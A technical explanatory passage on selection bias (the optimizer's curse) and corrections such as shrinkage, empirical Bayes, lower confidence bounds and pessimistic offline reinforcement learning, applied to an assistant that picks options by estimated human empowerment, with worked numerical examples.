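If every estimate has the same noise and the same prior, shrinkage gives every estimate the same weight. The ranking doesn't change, so the chosen option is the same as under greedy selection, and only the estimate reported for it improves.

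Shrinking estimates can reverse their ranking when some are noisier than others. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* on eight rounds of tests of the instructions for Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. In each round they compared up to three new versions with the current one for about 48 hours. Among the new versions that passed safety checks, they adopted the one with the largest gain in next-day retention (the share of users who came back the next day), if any showed a gain. Afterwards they shrank the measured gains of the adopted versions. Four of the rounds follow, in order of measured gain.

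| Round | Measured gain | Standard error | Weight | Shrunken gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.53% | 3.07% | 0.27 | 2.53% |
| 1 | 5.91% | 5.00% | 0.12 | 1.63% |
| 5 | 5.12% | 2.43% | 0.37 | 2.56% |
| 7 | 3.09% | 2.16% | 0.43 | 1.91% |

The winner of round 1 has the second-largest measured gain but the smallest shrunken gain, because its test was the noisiest. If these four versions had competed with each other, greedy selection would have chosen the one from round 8, and shrinkage would have chosen the one from round 5 by a tiny margin.

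Shrinkage can favour the option that is measured less well. Suppose two rooms both have estimates of 0.8 bits and the prior mean is 1.5. A weight of 0.9 on the estimate gives 0.87 bits for the familiar room, while a weight of 0.2 gives 1.36 for the unfamiliar one. When all the options look worse than average, the assistant will tend to pick the one it knows least about. This is sensible if unfamiliar rooms really are average but dangerous otherwise.

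### Estimating the prior from the options

Empirical Bayes means estimating the prior from the options themselves. Noise makes the estimates vary more than the true values do, so their variance is t² + s². If the assistant knows s², it can measure the variance of its estimates and subtract s² to get t². The average of the estimates serves as the prior mean.

Zhu and colleagues did this with all 19 versions they had tested, including the losers. The fitted prior had a mean of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%, while the average standard error was 3.05%. The correction was large because the noise was larger than the real variation. Multiplying the measured gains together gave a total improvement of 29.4%. The shrunken gains gave 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

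As a check, the researchers simulated their selection process and subtracted the bias they found, which gave 11.1%. However, the simulation drew its true effects from the same fitted prior, so it could not detect an error in that prior. The company's overall next-day retention rose by 13.7% over the same period, but there was no control group, and the app was changing in other ways.

With few options, empirical Bayes becomes erratic. Berman and colleagues give the formula for two:

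t² = half of [(difference between the estimates)² − sum of their noise variances], or zero if this is negative

If the two options are equally good and equally noisy, the weight on both estimates is zero 68% of the time. The estimates then shrink to the same number, and the assistant needs another way to choose between the options. Berman and colleagues also warn that shrinking toward the average will underestimate an option that really is far better than the rest.

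Tweedie's formula avoids having to specify a prior. If the noise is normal with known variance s², and f(V) is the density of estimates near V, then

posterior mean = V + s² × (slope of log f at V)

Above the most common values, f falls as V rises. More options lie just below V than just above it, so an estimate of V is more likely to be too high than too low. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of half a bit, and estimates become half as common with each additional half bit. The slope of log f is −1.39 per bit, so an estimate of 2 bits shrinks by 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35 bits, to 1.65. For a normal prior, the slope is −(V − m)/(t² + s²), and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

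Zhu and colleagues cite Bradley Efron's 2011 proposal to use the formula against selection bias. The formula requires the assistant to know how quickly estimates become rarer near the top of their range, which is hard because it has the fewest estimates there. The assistant might pool thousands of states from past use, but it would need to separate states with different noise levels or model the noise explicitly, since each noise level produces its own f.

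### What a prior over empowerment would need

A normal prior allows any value, but empowerment lies between zero and a ceiling that depends on the number of actions. A prior confined to that range keeps every posterior mean inside it, so the estimates don't need clipping. The prior should also allow for clusters of equal values. For example, doors usually work, so many hallways with four doors have exactly 2 bits of empowerment, and shrinkage should probably raise a noisy estimate of 1.8 bits for such a hallway.

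The prior for each state should draw on estimates for related states. If nine rooms on a corridor have reliable estimates near 1 bit, the prior mean for the tenth should be close to 1 bit, whatever the average for the building. A hierarchical prior does this by letting corridors vary around the building's average and rooms vary around their corridor's. The assistant must also model shared errors. Otherwise, if one wrong assumption about how the doors work skews the estimates for ten rooms, the assistant could treat them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

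Unfamiliar states may need a lower prior mean. People avoid places where they can do little, so the states in an assistant's records probably offer more empowerment than the states missing from them, and a prior fitted to those records will be too high for new states. Suppose the prior mean is 1.5 bits, and an unfamiliar state has an estimate of 2.5 bits that gets a weight of 0.1. The posterior mean is 1.6 bits, so the assistant would choose this state over a familiar one known to have 1.5. If unfamiliar states average only 0.8 bits and the prior mean is lowered to match, the posterior mean is 0.97 bits and the assistant would choose the familiar state. This penalty comes from a belief that new states are worse, so an assistant with evidence that they are better should raise their prior mean instead.

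The contrastive estimator of Myers and colleagues also complicates shrinkage because it leaves an unknown constant in every score. If the assistant shrinks scores toward their own average, the constant shifts the scores and the average equally and doesn't affect the ranking. If it shrinks them toward a fixed number such as zero, a positive constant gives an undeserved advantage to the least noisy scores, which have the highest weights.

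### Heavy tails

Noise has heavy tails when huge errors, though rare, are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. An empowerment model might be slightly wrong about most states and wildly wrong about a few, for example because it treats a painted door as a real one. This may not matter when there are only a handful of options, but among thousands, a few will have huge errors, and one of those will usually have the highest estimate. Searching more options then raises the highest estimate without improving the chosen state. If the tails are heavy enough, searching more makes the chosen state worse, because its true value falls back toward the average.

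Shrinkage has to take a different form when the assistant can't tell which estimates are noisier. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for nine estimates in ten and 3 for the tenth. The posterior mean is 1.41 for an estimate of 2 but only 0.64 for an estimate of 4, because the higher estimate has a 91% chance of being one of the noisy ones. The assistant should therefore prefer the option with the lower estimate, even though it applies the same rule to every estimate. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, a post about how to rank charities, cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the similar point that taking the top estimate can be predictably the wrong choice if reliability varies enough between options.

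Heavy tails in the true values have the opposite effect. If a few options really are exceptional and the noise is normal, an extreme estimate is probably close to the truth, and ordinary shrinkage lowers it too far. Mudd and colleagues designed their method for this situation. Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage gives each option its own prior variance, which grows with the size of its estimate. With a prior mean of zero, it subtracts

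4s²V / (V² + τ + 4s²)

where τ is a variance fitted to past experiments. With s² and τ both equal to 1, this lowers an estimate of 2 by 0.89 but an estimate of 10 by only 0.38. Ordinary shrinkage with a prior variance of 1 would lower the 10 by 5.

That suits product tests, which occasionally find a very large effect, but it works poorly for empowerment. A learned score can have very large errors, although the ceiling rules out very large true values. The hybrid method would barely shrink the largest estimates, which are the most suspect.

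### Product experiments at Meta

Mudd and colleagues first tested the method in simulations where they knew the true effects. They counted an experiment as a winner if its estimate was significant at the 5% level. The winners' uncorrected estimates were too high on average. Ordinary shrinkage with the correct prior had no average error, as the theorem predicts. It got worse the further the prior mean was set below the true mean, and it did worse than no correction when the true effects had very heavy tails. The hybrid method beat the uncorrected estimates in all of these tests, though ordinary shrinkage did better than the hybrid when its prior was correct.

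The field data came from 167 experiments in several of Meta's business units. Each experiment had about 940 experimental units, which could be clusters of users or advertisers. Meta had later repeated every experiment with the same treatment on a new sample, so the researchers could compare each original estimate with a second result. The average absolute difference between the estimate and the second result, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the uncorrected estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 for the hybrid method. Shrinkage reduced this error by 12%, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21%. Noise in the second results adds to all three figures, so the percentage reductions in error relative to the true effects were probably larger.

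This is good evidence that shrinkage makes reports more accurate, but it does not measure the overestimate caused by selection. Absolute error includes estimates that are too low as well as too high, so only the simulations show directly how much upward bias the method removes. Shrinkage also did not improve interval coverage in the field data. In an earlier version of the study under the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) found that the 90% intervals contained the result 92% of the time without correction and 91% with either kind of shrinkage.

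### Accurate reports or better choices

The Meta study did not test whether shrinkage would have led to better launches. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman and colleagues used simulations to compare corrections on both counts. Besides the tests with two treatments, they ran a simulation that imitated Optimizely, a commercial platform for product experiments. The simulation had two to ten versions of a page and 5,700 visitors, and 82% of the versions had no effect.

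With few versions, shrinkage gave the smallest squared error and cross-fitting gave the least bias. With more versions, bootstrap corrections, which resample the data to estimate how far the winner's figure is inflated, gave the smallest squared error. But the uncorrected estimates led to the lowest regret for every number of versions. As in the tests with two treatments, the options had similar noise, so shrinkage could do little to improve the choice.

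Some corrections make choices worse. Sample splitting removes the bias by using half the data to choose an option and the other half to estimate its value, but choosing with less data leads to more mistakes. By Berman and colleagues' formula, if two treatments differ by half a standard deviation and each has 20 people, the chance of picking the worse one is 5.7% with all the data and 13.2% with half. An assistant that needs both a good choice and an unbiased estimate of its value shouldn't take both from a split sample. It can choose with all its data and calculate the estimate separately.

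### One model for choosing and judging

An assistant that plans with a world model will often use the same model to report how much control its plan gives the person. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined this practice in management research in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They found 55 recent papers that fitted a model to data, used it to choose a policy and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 estimated the improvement with a fitted model, and 35 did so with the same model they had used to choose the policy.

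To find out how misleading this can be, the researchers simulated the placement of refugees in 43 cities. A refugee's chance of finding work was the average of one number for the person and one for the city. Each city had a fixed number of places, so no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. The researchers trained models on 33,000 past placements and used them to assign 1,000 new refugees. Boosted decision trees, the type of model used in an earlier study of real placements, predicted a gain of about 60%. Two other types of model predicted smaller gains, which were also false.

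Random noise is only part of the cause. In one of their constructed cases, the outcome rises steadily with a setting until shortly before the setting's maximum, then drops to zero. If the drop begins at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a straight line fitted to unlimited, noise-free data predicts 95% of the peak outcome at a setting of 1. The optimizer therefore picks that setting, where the true outcome is zero. Shrinkage based on sampling noise would not help, because with unlimited data s² is zero and the estimate gets a weight of 1.

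Shrinkage works less well when nearly all past refugees went to city B and a person's outcome is b times a personal trait x in either city. The data can't be used to tell whether x has an effect in both cities or only in city B. Ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small, attributes half of the effect to x in both cities and half to x in city B alone. The model then recommends city B for everyone with a positive x and city A for everyone else, and predicts an average gain of about 0.2b when the true gain is zero. Splitting the data doesn't reveal the error, because models trained on each half make the same mistake.

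Ridge regression is itself a form of shrinkage, since its coefficients are posterior means under a normal prior centred on zero. If the true coefficients came from that prior, the predicted gains would be right on average. The false gain arises because the prior makes an effect specific to city B no less likely than a general one, and the data are too lopsided to correct this. An assistant that has nearly always watched people in the same kitchen could similarly credit the kitchen's layout for control that came from the people's skill.

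Retraining the models on resampled data did not reliably remove the false gains. For one type of model, the retrained versions repeated the original's errors, and the bias stayed as large. Bastani and colleagues also tried a method that uses only cases where a refugee's actual placement matched the one the new policy would have made, giving more weight to rarer placements. This method is unbiased, but with 43 cities there were so few matches that its estimates were too noisy to be useful.

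### The dispute over priors

In online debates about ranking charities, critics have objected that shrinkage only moves the problem to choosing the prior. If several priors seem equally reasonable but favour different options, the formula does not help choose between them. Averaging the priors requires weights, and several sets of weights may seem reasonable too.

Defenders reply that the optimizer's curse is a predictable overestimate, and that someone who reports posterior means has no reason, given their own beliefs, to expect their estimates to be too high. Such a person may still be wrong, but so may anyone who lacks information. Every method rests on some unproven assumption, and people who distrust uncertain estimates too much end up choosing reliable but poor options.

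The reply is a convincing defence of shrinkage over raw estimates. Using raw estimates amounts to assuming an infinitely wide prior, which can't be right for a quantity with a minimum and a maximum. But the choice of prior still matters. In the Ash tests, the prior mean of 1.02% came from only 19 noisy results, so it is uncertain by about 0.8 percentage points. Centring the same prior on zero, as Mudd and colleagues do in practice, would reduce the total gain from 13.2% to about 7.7%.

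The assistant can check whether the choice of prior affects a decision. Suppose a familiar state is known to have 1.5 bits of empowerment, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 2.3 bits, which gets a weight of 0.4. If the prior mean is m, the posterior mean of the unfamiliar state is 0.92 + 0.6m, which exceeds 1.5 only if m is above about 0.97 bits. If all reasonable values of m are well above 0.97, or all are well below it, disagreement about the prior mean doesn't affect this decision. If reasonable values fall on both sides, the assistant has grounds to gather more data or ask the person before acting.

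### Checking a prior when true values stay hidden

Meta could repeat an experiment and compare the results. An assistant rarely has an equivalent check, because empowerment depends on everything the person could have done, and the assistant sees only what they did. Estimating the same state again with the same model repeats many of the same errors.

Random assignment also keeps the errors in product tests close to zero on average, so nearly all the error is noise. A world model has persistent errors as well as noise. If these persistent errors vary between states with variance β², the estimates have a total variance of t² + β² + s². Empirical Bayes subtracts only the noise variance, s², so it treats the persistent errors as real differences in empowerment. If t², β² and s² are equal, it gives each estimate a weight of 2/3 instead of the correct 1/3, and the assistant shrinks its estimates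 half as much as it should.

Researchers can measure β² in small simulated rooms, where they can calculate empowerment exactly, but the errors may be larger in a real home. There, the assistant could test individual predictions, for example by checking whether a door it expects to work actually opens. This would catch some options the person doesn't really have, although each check tests only part of an empowerment estimate.

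## Choosing by a lower confidence bound: what the theorems guarantee

Shrinkage needs a prior, which an assistant may have little basis for choosing. With a lower confidence bound (LCB), the assistant needs only an estimate and a limit on its error. It scores each option by the lowest plausible value given the data, then takes the option with the highest score.

Most of the theory behind this rule comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from a fixed set of records and can't run new trials. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, name medicine and self-driving cars as fields where trials can be too expensive or risky. An assistant is in the same position when it plans from recordings of people and its mistakes are hard to undo, such as locking someone out of their home, but not when it can try an action, such as opening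 a door, to see whether it works.

When trials are possible, learning programs often add a bonus for uncertainty. If the bonus leads the program to an overrated option, trying that option exposes the error. Without trials, nothing corrects the overestimate before the assistant acts on it, so offline methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty.

### The rule for a single choice

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyze the rule for k options whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The score of an option with N observations is

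average payoff − √( ln(2k/δ) / 2N )

where δ sets how often the assistant will accept a failure of the bounds. An option with no observations gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. To apply the rule to empowerment, the assistant could divide each estimate by its ceiling in bits.

They illustrate the rule with an option that always pays 0.5 and several others that pay 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the best option has been observed 1,000 times and ten inferior options once each. There is a 94% chance that at least one inferior option paid 1 on its only trial. Greedy selection then picks an inferior option, so its average regret is 0.24. With δ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.06 for the best option and 1.74 for each of the others. The best option scores 0.44 and no other can score above −0.74, so the LCB rule always chooses correctly.

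More data on the best option would not help greedy selection here. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for any total of at least 500 observations, there is a problem on which greedy selection has an average regret of nearly 0.3, even though at least 91% of the observations are of the best option. On such problems, the LCB rule's regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is now the total number of observations.

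The general guarantee has a short proof, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe as folklore. Suppose every estimate is within its penalty of the true value. Call the option with the highest LCB the winner and the option with the highest true value the best. Then:

best's true value − winner's true value
≤ best's true value − (winner's estimate − winner's penalty)
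≤ best's true value − (best's estimate − best's penalty)
≤ 2 × best's penalty

The first step holds because the winner's true value is at least its LCB, and the second because no option has a higher LCB than the winner. The last step holds because the best option's estimate is at most one penalty below its true value. The penalties of the other options do not appear in the result, however large they are.

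If the assistant reports the LCB as the option's value, the selection overestimate also disappears, since the true value is never below the reported one. However, the reported value will usually be too low. To give an accurate number, the assistant can choose by the LCB but report a posterior mean.

The proof requires every estimate to be within its penalty of the true value at once, so the penalties must grow with the number of options. If the noise is normal, the penalty that gives a 95% chance that no LCB exceeds the true value is about 2.6 standard deviations for ten options and about 5.2 for half a million.

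### Penalties over several steps

An assistant's choices also affect which choices come later. Jin and colleagues handle this with pessimistic value iteration, which works backward from the last of H steps. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and the procedure repeats the following operations:

1. For each state and action, use the data to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows.
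2. Subtract a penalty at least as large as the possible error in that estimate.
3. Raise the result to zero if it is negative, and lower it to the number of steps remaining if it is higher than that.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and record that result as the state's value.
5. Move back one step and use the recorded values as the values of the states that follow.

Suppose an assistant can take a person to a familiar kitchen or to a workshop it hardly knows. The best action in the kitchen has an estimated value of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, which leaves 0.55. The best action in the workshop has an estimated value of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5, which leaves 0.4. If the trip to either room earns no reward and has its own penalty of 0.05, the totals are 0.50 and 0.35, so the assistant chooses the kitchen, while greedy selection would choose the workshop.

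Their main theorem says that, if the penalties cover all the errors,

regret ≤ 2 × (sum of the penalties along the best policy's path, on average)

If the kitchen really is better, regret is at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.2, however little the assistant knows about the workshop. If the workshop is better, the limit is 1.1, which guarantees nothing because the whole plan can't earn more than 1.

The proof divides regret into three parts. The first is the optimizer's curse, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation, and the penalties make it zero or negative. The second comes from imperfect optimization, and choosing the action with the highest penalized estimate in each state makes it zero or negative too. The third is uncertainty about the best policy. For problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve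 on this third part by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

### Why only good options need coverage

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, trace the benefit of pessimism to an asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates. For any way of scoring options, they prove that

regret ≤ min over options (shortfall + underestimate) + max over options (overestimate)

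where an option's shortfall is how far its true value lies below the best. The minimum is small if the data measure one good option reasonably well. The maximum is small only if no option at all is badly overestimated. Underestimating ninety-nine rooms out of a hundred does no harm if the remaining room is nearly the best, while overestimating a single room can ruin the choice.

A penalty reduces overestimates at the price of larger underestimates. In their version, a setting α between 0 and 1 controls how much of the full penalty the assistant subtracts. The regret bound becomes

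min over policies [shortfall + (1 + α) × uncertainty] + (1 − α) × (largest uncertainty of any policy)

Suppose one policy is 0.1 bits short of the best and uncertain by 0.1 bits, while the least familiar policy is uncertain by 1.5 bits. Without pessimism, the bound is at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.7 bits. With α at 0.5, it falls to 1.0, and with full pessimism to 0.3.

This bound never gets worse as α rises, because no policy is more uncertain than the least certain one. Buckman and colleagues nevertheless write that the best α generally lies between the extremes, and experiments such as theirs are needed to find it. A worst-case regret bound does not measure how often the penalty makes the assistant reject a good option.

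They do argue that greedy methods will usually perform close to their worst case in real tasks. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data can't cover most of them, so a greedy method will probably greatly overestimate at least one bad policy. This seems right for games and robot control, but it is less certain for an assistant in a home, where many actions would hardly change what the person can do and choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

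Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by a number, C*. For a single choice, the best option accounts for at least a fraction 1/C* of the observations. Ignoring logarithms and constants, regret under the LCB rule is at most √(C*/N), where N is the number of observations. If 100 of 1,000 observations are of the best option, C* is 10 and the bound is √(10/1000) = 0.1. If the data barely cover the best option, the same argument applies to any other option they do cover, so the assistant will do nearly as well as the best of those.

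When the data come from an expert, an alternative to the LCB rule is to pick the most frequent option. If the best option accounts for two thirds of 100 observations, this gives an average regret of at most 0.003, while √(C*/N) is 0.12. The method suits an assistant trained on recordings of a skilled carer. But it can fail completely if the best option makes up less than half the data, and provably no single penalty size makes the LCB rule optimal in both cases. When there are at least two different situations to choose in, however, the LCB rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors for every value of C*, and the assistant doesn't need to know C*.

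A cruder form of pessimism penalizes a policy for departing from the behaviour in the records. Buckman and colleagues show that this can fail to find the best policy even with unlimited data. If future rewards lose 1% of their weight per step, the method also becomes pure imitation once the penalty coefficient α reaches just 0.01.

### Greedy and optimistic rules

The case for pessimism so far assumes that the data cover a good option. Xiao and colleagues drop this assumption. They fix the number of observations of each option, let any option be the best, and compare rules of the form

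estimate + α / √(number of observations)

Here α is unrelated to the setting in the previous formula. A negative α gives the LCB rule, zero gives greedy selection, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favours uncertain options. They prove that all three are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, which means that no other rule has a much smaller worst-case regret.

This happens because of the least-observed option. The pessimistic rule may pass it over when it is the best, and the other two rules may pick it when it is bad. No rule can distinguish these cases without data, so every rule has a worst case of roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of observations of that option.

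Their bounds on individual problems differ across the three rules. An option's width is the possible error in its estimate, which is √(2 ln(k/δ)/n) for an option with n observations. In the table, option i is the one that minimizes the bound, and each bound also has a small added term, δ.

| Rule | Limit on regret | When the limit is small |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (LCB) | shortfall of i + 2 × width of i | the data measure a good option well |
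| Greedy | shortfall of i + width of i + largest width among options worse than i | the data measure a good option and all worse ones well |
| Optimistic | shortfall of i + 2 × largest width among options worse than i | the data measure well every option worse than some good one |

Suppose three rooms have true values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. If only the middle room is well measured, with a width of 0.05 compared with 0.5 for the others, the LCB rule's limit on loss is 0.2. The limits for greedy and optimistic selection are at least 0.6, the loss from picking the worst room. If only the worst room is well measured, the optimistic rule's limit is 0.2 and the other two rules have no useful guarantee. This second case might arise if the assistant's records came mostly from incidents in which people got stuck.

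Xiao and colleagues simulated both situations with 100 options. The true values were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, each observation had noise with a standard deviation of 1, and regret was averaged over 500 runs. The LCB rule had the lowest regret when 30% of the observations were of the best option, or of the tenth best, and the rest were spread evenly. The optimistic rule had the lowest regret when the best option, or the ten best, had hardly any observations.

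Which situation is more common depends on how the data arise. If a random half of ten options is well measured and the rest have one observation each, the LCB rule has a better bound than the optimistic rule at least 99.6% of the time. The only exception is when the five well-measured options are the five worst. With two options, one well measured, the guarantee is only 50%. Simulations of actual regret showed the same pattern. With two options, the LCB and optimistic rules each won half the problems. As the number of options grew, the share of problems in which the LCB rule beat both other rules approached 100%.

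This is a good argument for pessimism when an assistant compares many options, but it assumes that the amount of data on an option is unrelated to its quality. People tend to avoid places that offer little control, which would favour the LCB rule further because good options would have more data. Records of accidents or complaints would have the opposite effect, because they contain more data on bad options. The assistant therefore needs an assumption about why some options have little data, just as it did when choosing a prior mean for unfamiliar states.

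They also show that no rule can come close to the best possible regret on every problem. With two options, a rule that leans toward one of them does extremely well when that option is better. Two rules that lean in opposite directions can both be minimax optimal, but no single rule can match both. It will fall behind one of them by a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of observations of the less-observed option.

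One standard that does favour pessimism divides regret by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value when that option is already known. By this standard, the LCB rule is nearly optimal, and the other two can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose one option is better by 0.1 and has a huge number of observations, while the other has one observation with a standard deviation of 1. The greedy rule still chooses wrongly at least 46% of the time, for an average regret of 0.046 that further data on the better option can't remove, whereas the LCB rule's regret falls toward zero.

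The standard allows large regret when the best option is poorly measured. That is reasonable for judging how well a rule uses its data, but large regret means the same loss of control for a person whether the best option was measured well or poorly. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a description of what pessimism achieves, and it is consistent with their finding that every rule fails on some problems.

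### When penalties add up

Pessimistic value iteration applies a penalty at every step, and the penalties add up. Each penalty also grows with the number of steps, H, because more future reward is at stake. When the data cover the best path well, the bound that Jin and colleagues prove is proportional to H²/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes. Doubling H multiplies the bound by four, and bringing it back down takes sixteen times as many episodes.

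Part of this caution is unnecessary, because the errors at different steps can't always be at their worst together. Suppose the data imply that the squared errors over ten steps add up to at most 0.01. Any one step could be wrong by 0.1, so penalizing each step for its own worst case gives a total penalty of 1.0. But if one step is wrong by 0.1, the other nine must be exactly right. The total error is largest when every step is wrong by about 0.032, which adds up to about 0.32.

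This can change the choice. Suppose a ten-step plan has an estimated value of 7.0 and another plan has a known value of 6.5. Separate penalties lower the first to 6.0, so the assistant picks the second. The joint limit lowers the first only to 6.68, so the assistant picks the first. If the estimate of 7.0 was right, the separate penalties make the assistant's choice 0.5 less useful.

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to whole value functions. The Bellman equation requires a state's value to equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For each policy, the method collects the candidate value functions that nearly satisfy this equation on the data. It scores the policy by the lowest value any of them gives the starting state, then picks the policy with the highest score. An assistant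 using this method takes the worst case once, over these whole value functions, instead of separately at every step.

In problems with d linear features and a small set of actions, Xie and colleagues prove a bound that requires about 1/d as much data as the bound for pessimistic value iteration, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their bound still grows with the square of the effective number of steps, so good performance over long plans remains hard to guarantee.

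The exact method is also impractical, because it must find the worst case for every policy. A practical version alternates between finding a pessimistic value function for the current policy and shifting the policy toward actions to which that function assigns high values. This version has a weaker guarantee. Halving its bound takes 32 times as much data in general and eight times as much in the linear case, compared with four times as much for the exact method.

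### The worst case over a set of hypotheses

The same principle can apply to rival explanations of how the world works. The assistant keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible, calculates each option's empowerment under each of them, and scores the option by the lowest result. Writers on AI safety have proposed this as a remedy for the optimizer's curse. It also has a basis in decision theory. As Xiao and colleagues note, Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including an aversion to uncertainty, ranks options by their worst case across hypotheses.

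If the hypotheses can set each option's value independently, this rule is the same as the LCB rule. Its advantage over the LCB rule is that it can also handle errors that options share. In the refugee example of Bastani and colleagues, a model with little data on city A predicted a false gain from sending people with a negative trait there. Under one plausible hypothesis, the trait matters equally in both cities, and those people do no better in A. The worst-case value of moving them then equals the value of leaving them in B, so the predicted gain disappears.

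This protection depends on the set including the right hypothesis, but a set that is too broad makes the assistant too cautious. Suppose a familiar room offers 1 bit under every hypothesis, and a new room offers 2 bits unless its doors lock behind the person, in which case it offers none. If the assistant gives the locking hypothesis a 1% probability, the new room is worth 1.98 bits on average. The worst-case rule still chooses the familiar room, which the assistant expects to be worth 0.98 bits less. If the assistant drops hypotheses with a probability below 2%, it chooses the new room. With a broad enough set, every new action is disastrous under some hypothesis, so the assistant never does anything unfamiliar.

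### What the guarantees need from an empowerment estimate

All these results require penalties that cover the errors. In offline reinforcement learning, the program can average the recorded rewards. But a person's empowerment is never recorded, and plug-in estimates of it are biased upward. In the earlier example of five actions that have no effect on 20 outcomes, with 100 samples, subtracting two standard deviations from the average estimate still leaves 0.47 bits, although the true value is zero. The assistant must therefore remove the bias before subtracting a penalty.

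After that, the assistant no longer favours the more chaotic place under the LCB rule, because the place with 20 outcomes scores about −0.18 bits on average and a similar place with four outcomes scores −0.07. However, the penalty does not cover persistent errors in a world model, because it shrinks as the data grow and those errors may not.

Empowerment also needs broader coverage than the theorems suggest, because it depends on actions the person rarely takes. Data that cover the best room well in the ordinary sense might show the person using only one of its four doors. Effective empowerment is easier to cover.

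A further obstacle is specific to mutual information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns N samples into a lower bound and is right at least 99% of the time whatever the true distribution. They prove that, with at least 50 samples, the bound will be no higher than

2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time, even if the true mutual information is far greater.

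The reason resembles the birthday problem. A sample of 1,000 observations with no repeats would look much the same whether there were tens of millions of possible outcomes or infinitely many. A method that must be right in both cases can't report more information than the smaller number of outcomes allows.

They also prove a stricter limit of ln N nats for an unusual case in which the method knows exactly how often each pair of inputs and outputs occurs, but has only samples to show how often they would pair up by chance. Here the danger is an event too rare to appear in the sample that would greatly reduce the true value. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a similar limit for methods that have only samples of both kinds, and concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information. In bits, the limits are:

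| Samples | General limit | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.5 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 47.1 | 19.9 |

These limits matter for long plans but not for the next step alone, where five actions can carry at most 2.32 bits. Suppose a person has four reliable actions per step, and every sequence leads to a different result. A state that allows 15 steps has 30 bits of empowerment. One that allows 20 steps has 40 bits, and so about a thousand times as many reachable futures. With 1,000 samples, neither state can reliably get a guaranteed score above 27.1 bits, so the scores can't reflect the true difference. Certifying 40 bits would take at least 86,000 samples by the general limit and about a trillion by the stricter one.

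The limit applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. McAllester and Stratos point out that it need not hold if the number of possible outcomes is known to be small, as in Mohamed and Rezende's rooms. They also propose estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, which can give large and realistic values. But this estimate can be too high or too low, so it isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

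Knowing how often the person takes each action also removes the limit. Suppose a simulated person chooses equally among all the 20-step sequences, which carry 40 bits, and a decoder identifies the right sequence in all of 1,000 fresh trials. The assistant can then be 99% confident that the decoder fails less than 0.5% of the time. If the decoder always spreads 1% of its probability evenly over all the sequences, its rare failures lower the guaranteed bound only slightly, to about 39.8 bits. This works in a simulator, where the designers set the action probabilities, but with a real person the assistant has to estimate them.

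In an ordinary building, the assistant can get useful bounds by assuming it knows the layout and only has to learn how reliable the doors are. In the earlier hallway with four equally reliable doors, one failure in ten attempts gives an estimate of 1.37 bits. But the assistant can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 39%, which guarantees at least 0.41 bits. With ten failures in 100 attempts, that limit falls to 16% and the guarantee rises to 1.10 bits. If one of the doors is only painted on the wall, the assumed layout is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

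## The corrections compared on one worked example

The regret theorems limit how badly a rule can do, but they don't show how it does on average. The example below uses invented inputs, including the distribution of true values, so each rule's average performance can be calculated. It assumes that empowerment is normally distributed, which ignores its floor and ceiling. Every result is an average over many repetitions of the decision.

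### Ten options with equal noise

An assistant compares ten rooms. Their true empowerment varies around 2 bits with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71. Greedy selection picks the highest of the ten estimates, which averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 2 + 1.54 × 0.71 = 3.09 bits. Half the variance in the estimates is noise, so on average only half of the chosen room's lead over the mean is real. Its true empowerment averages 2.54 bits, and the overestimate averages 0.54 bits.

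Shrinkage halves each estimate's distance from 2, so the assistant still picks the same room, now with an estimate of 2.54 bits. An LCB that subtracts one standard deviation lowers every estimate by 0.5, which also leaves the choice unchanged and gives an estimate of 2.59. Neither correction therefore makes the assistant more or less useful. An assistant that knew the true values would get 2.77 bits, 0.23 more than the assistant gets with either correction.

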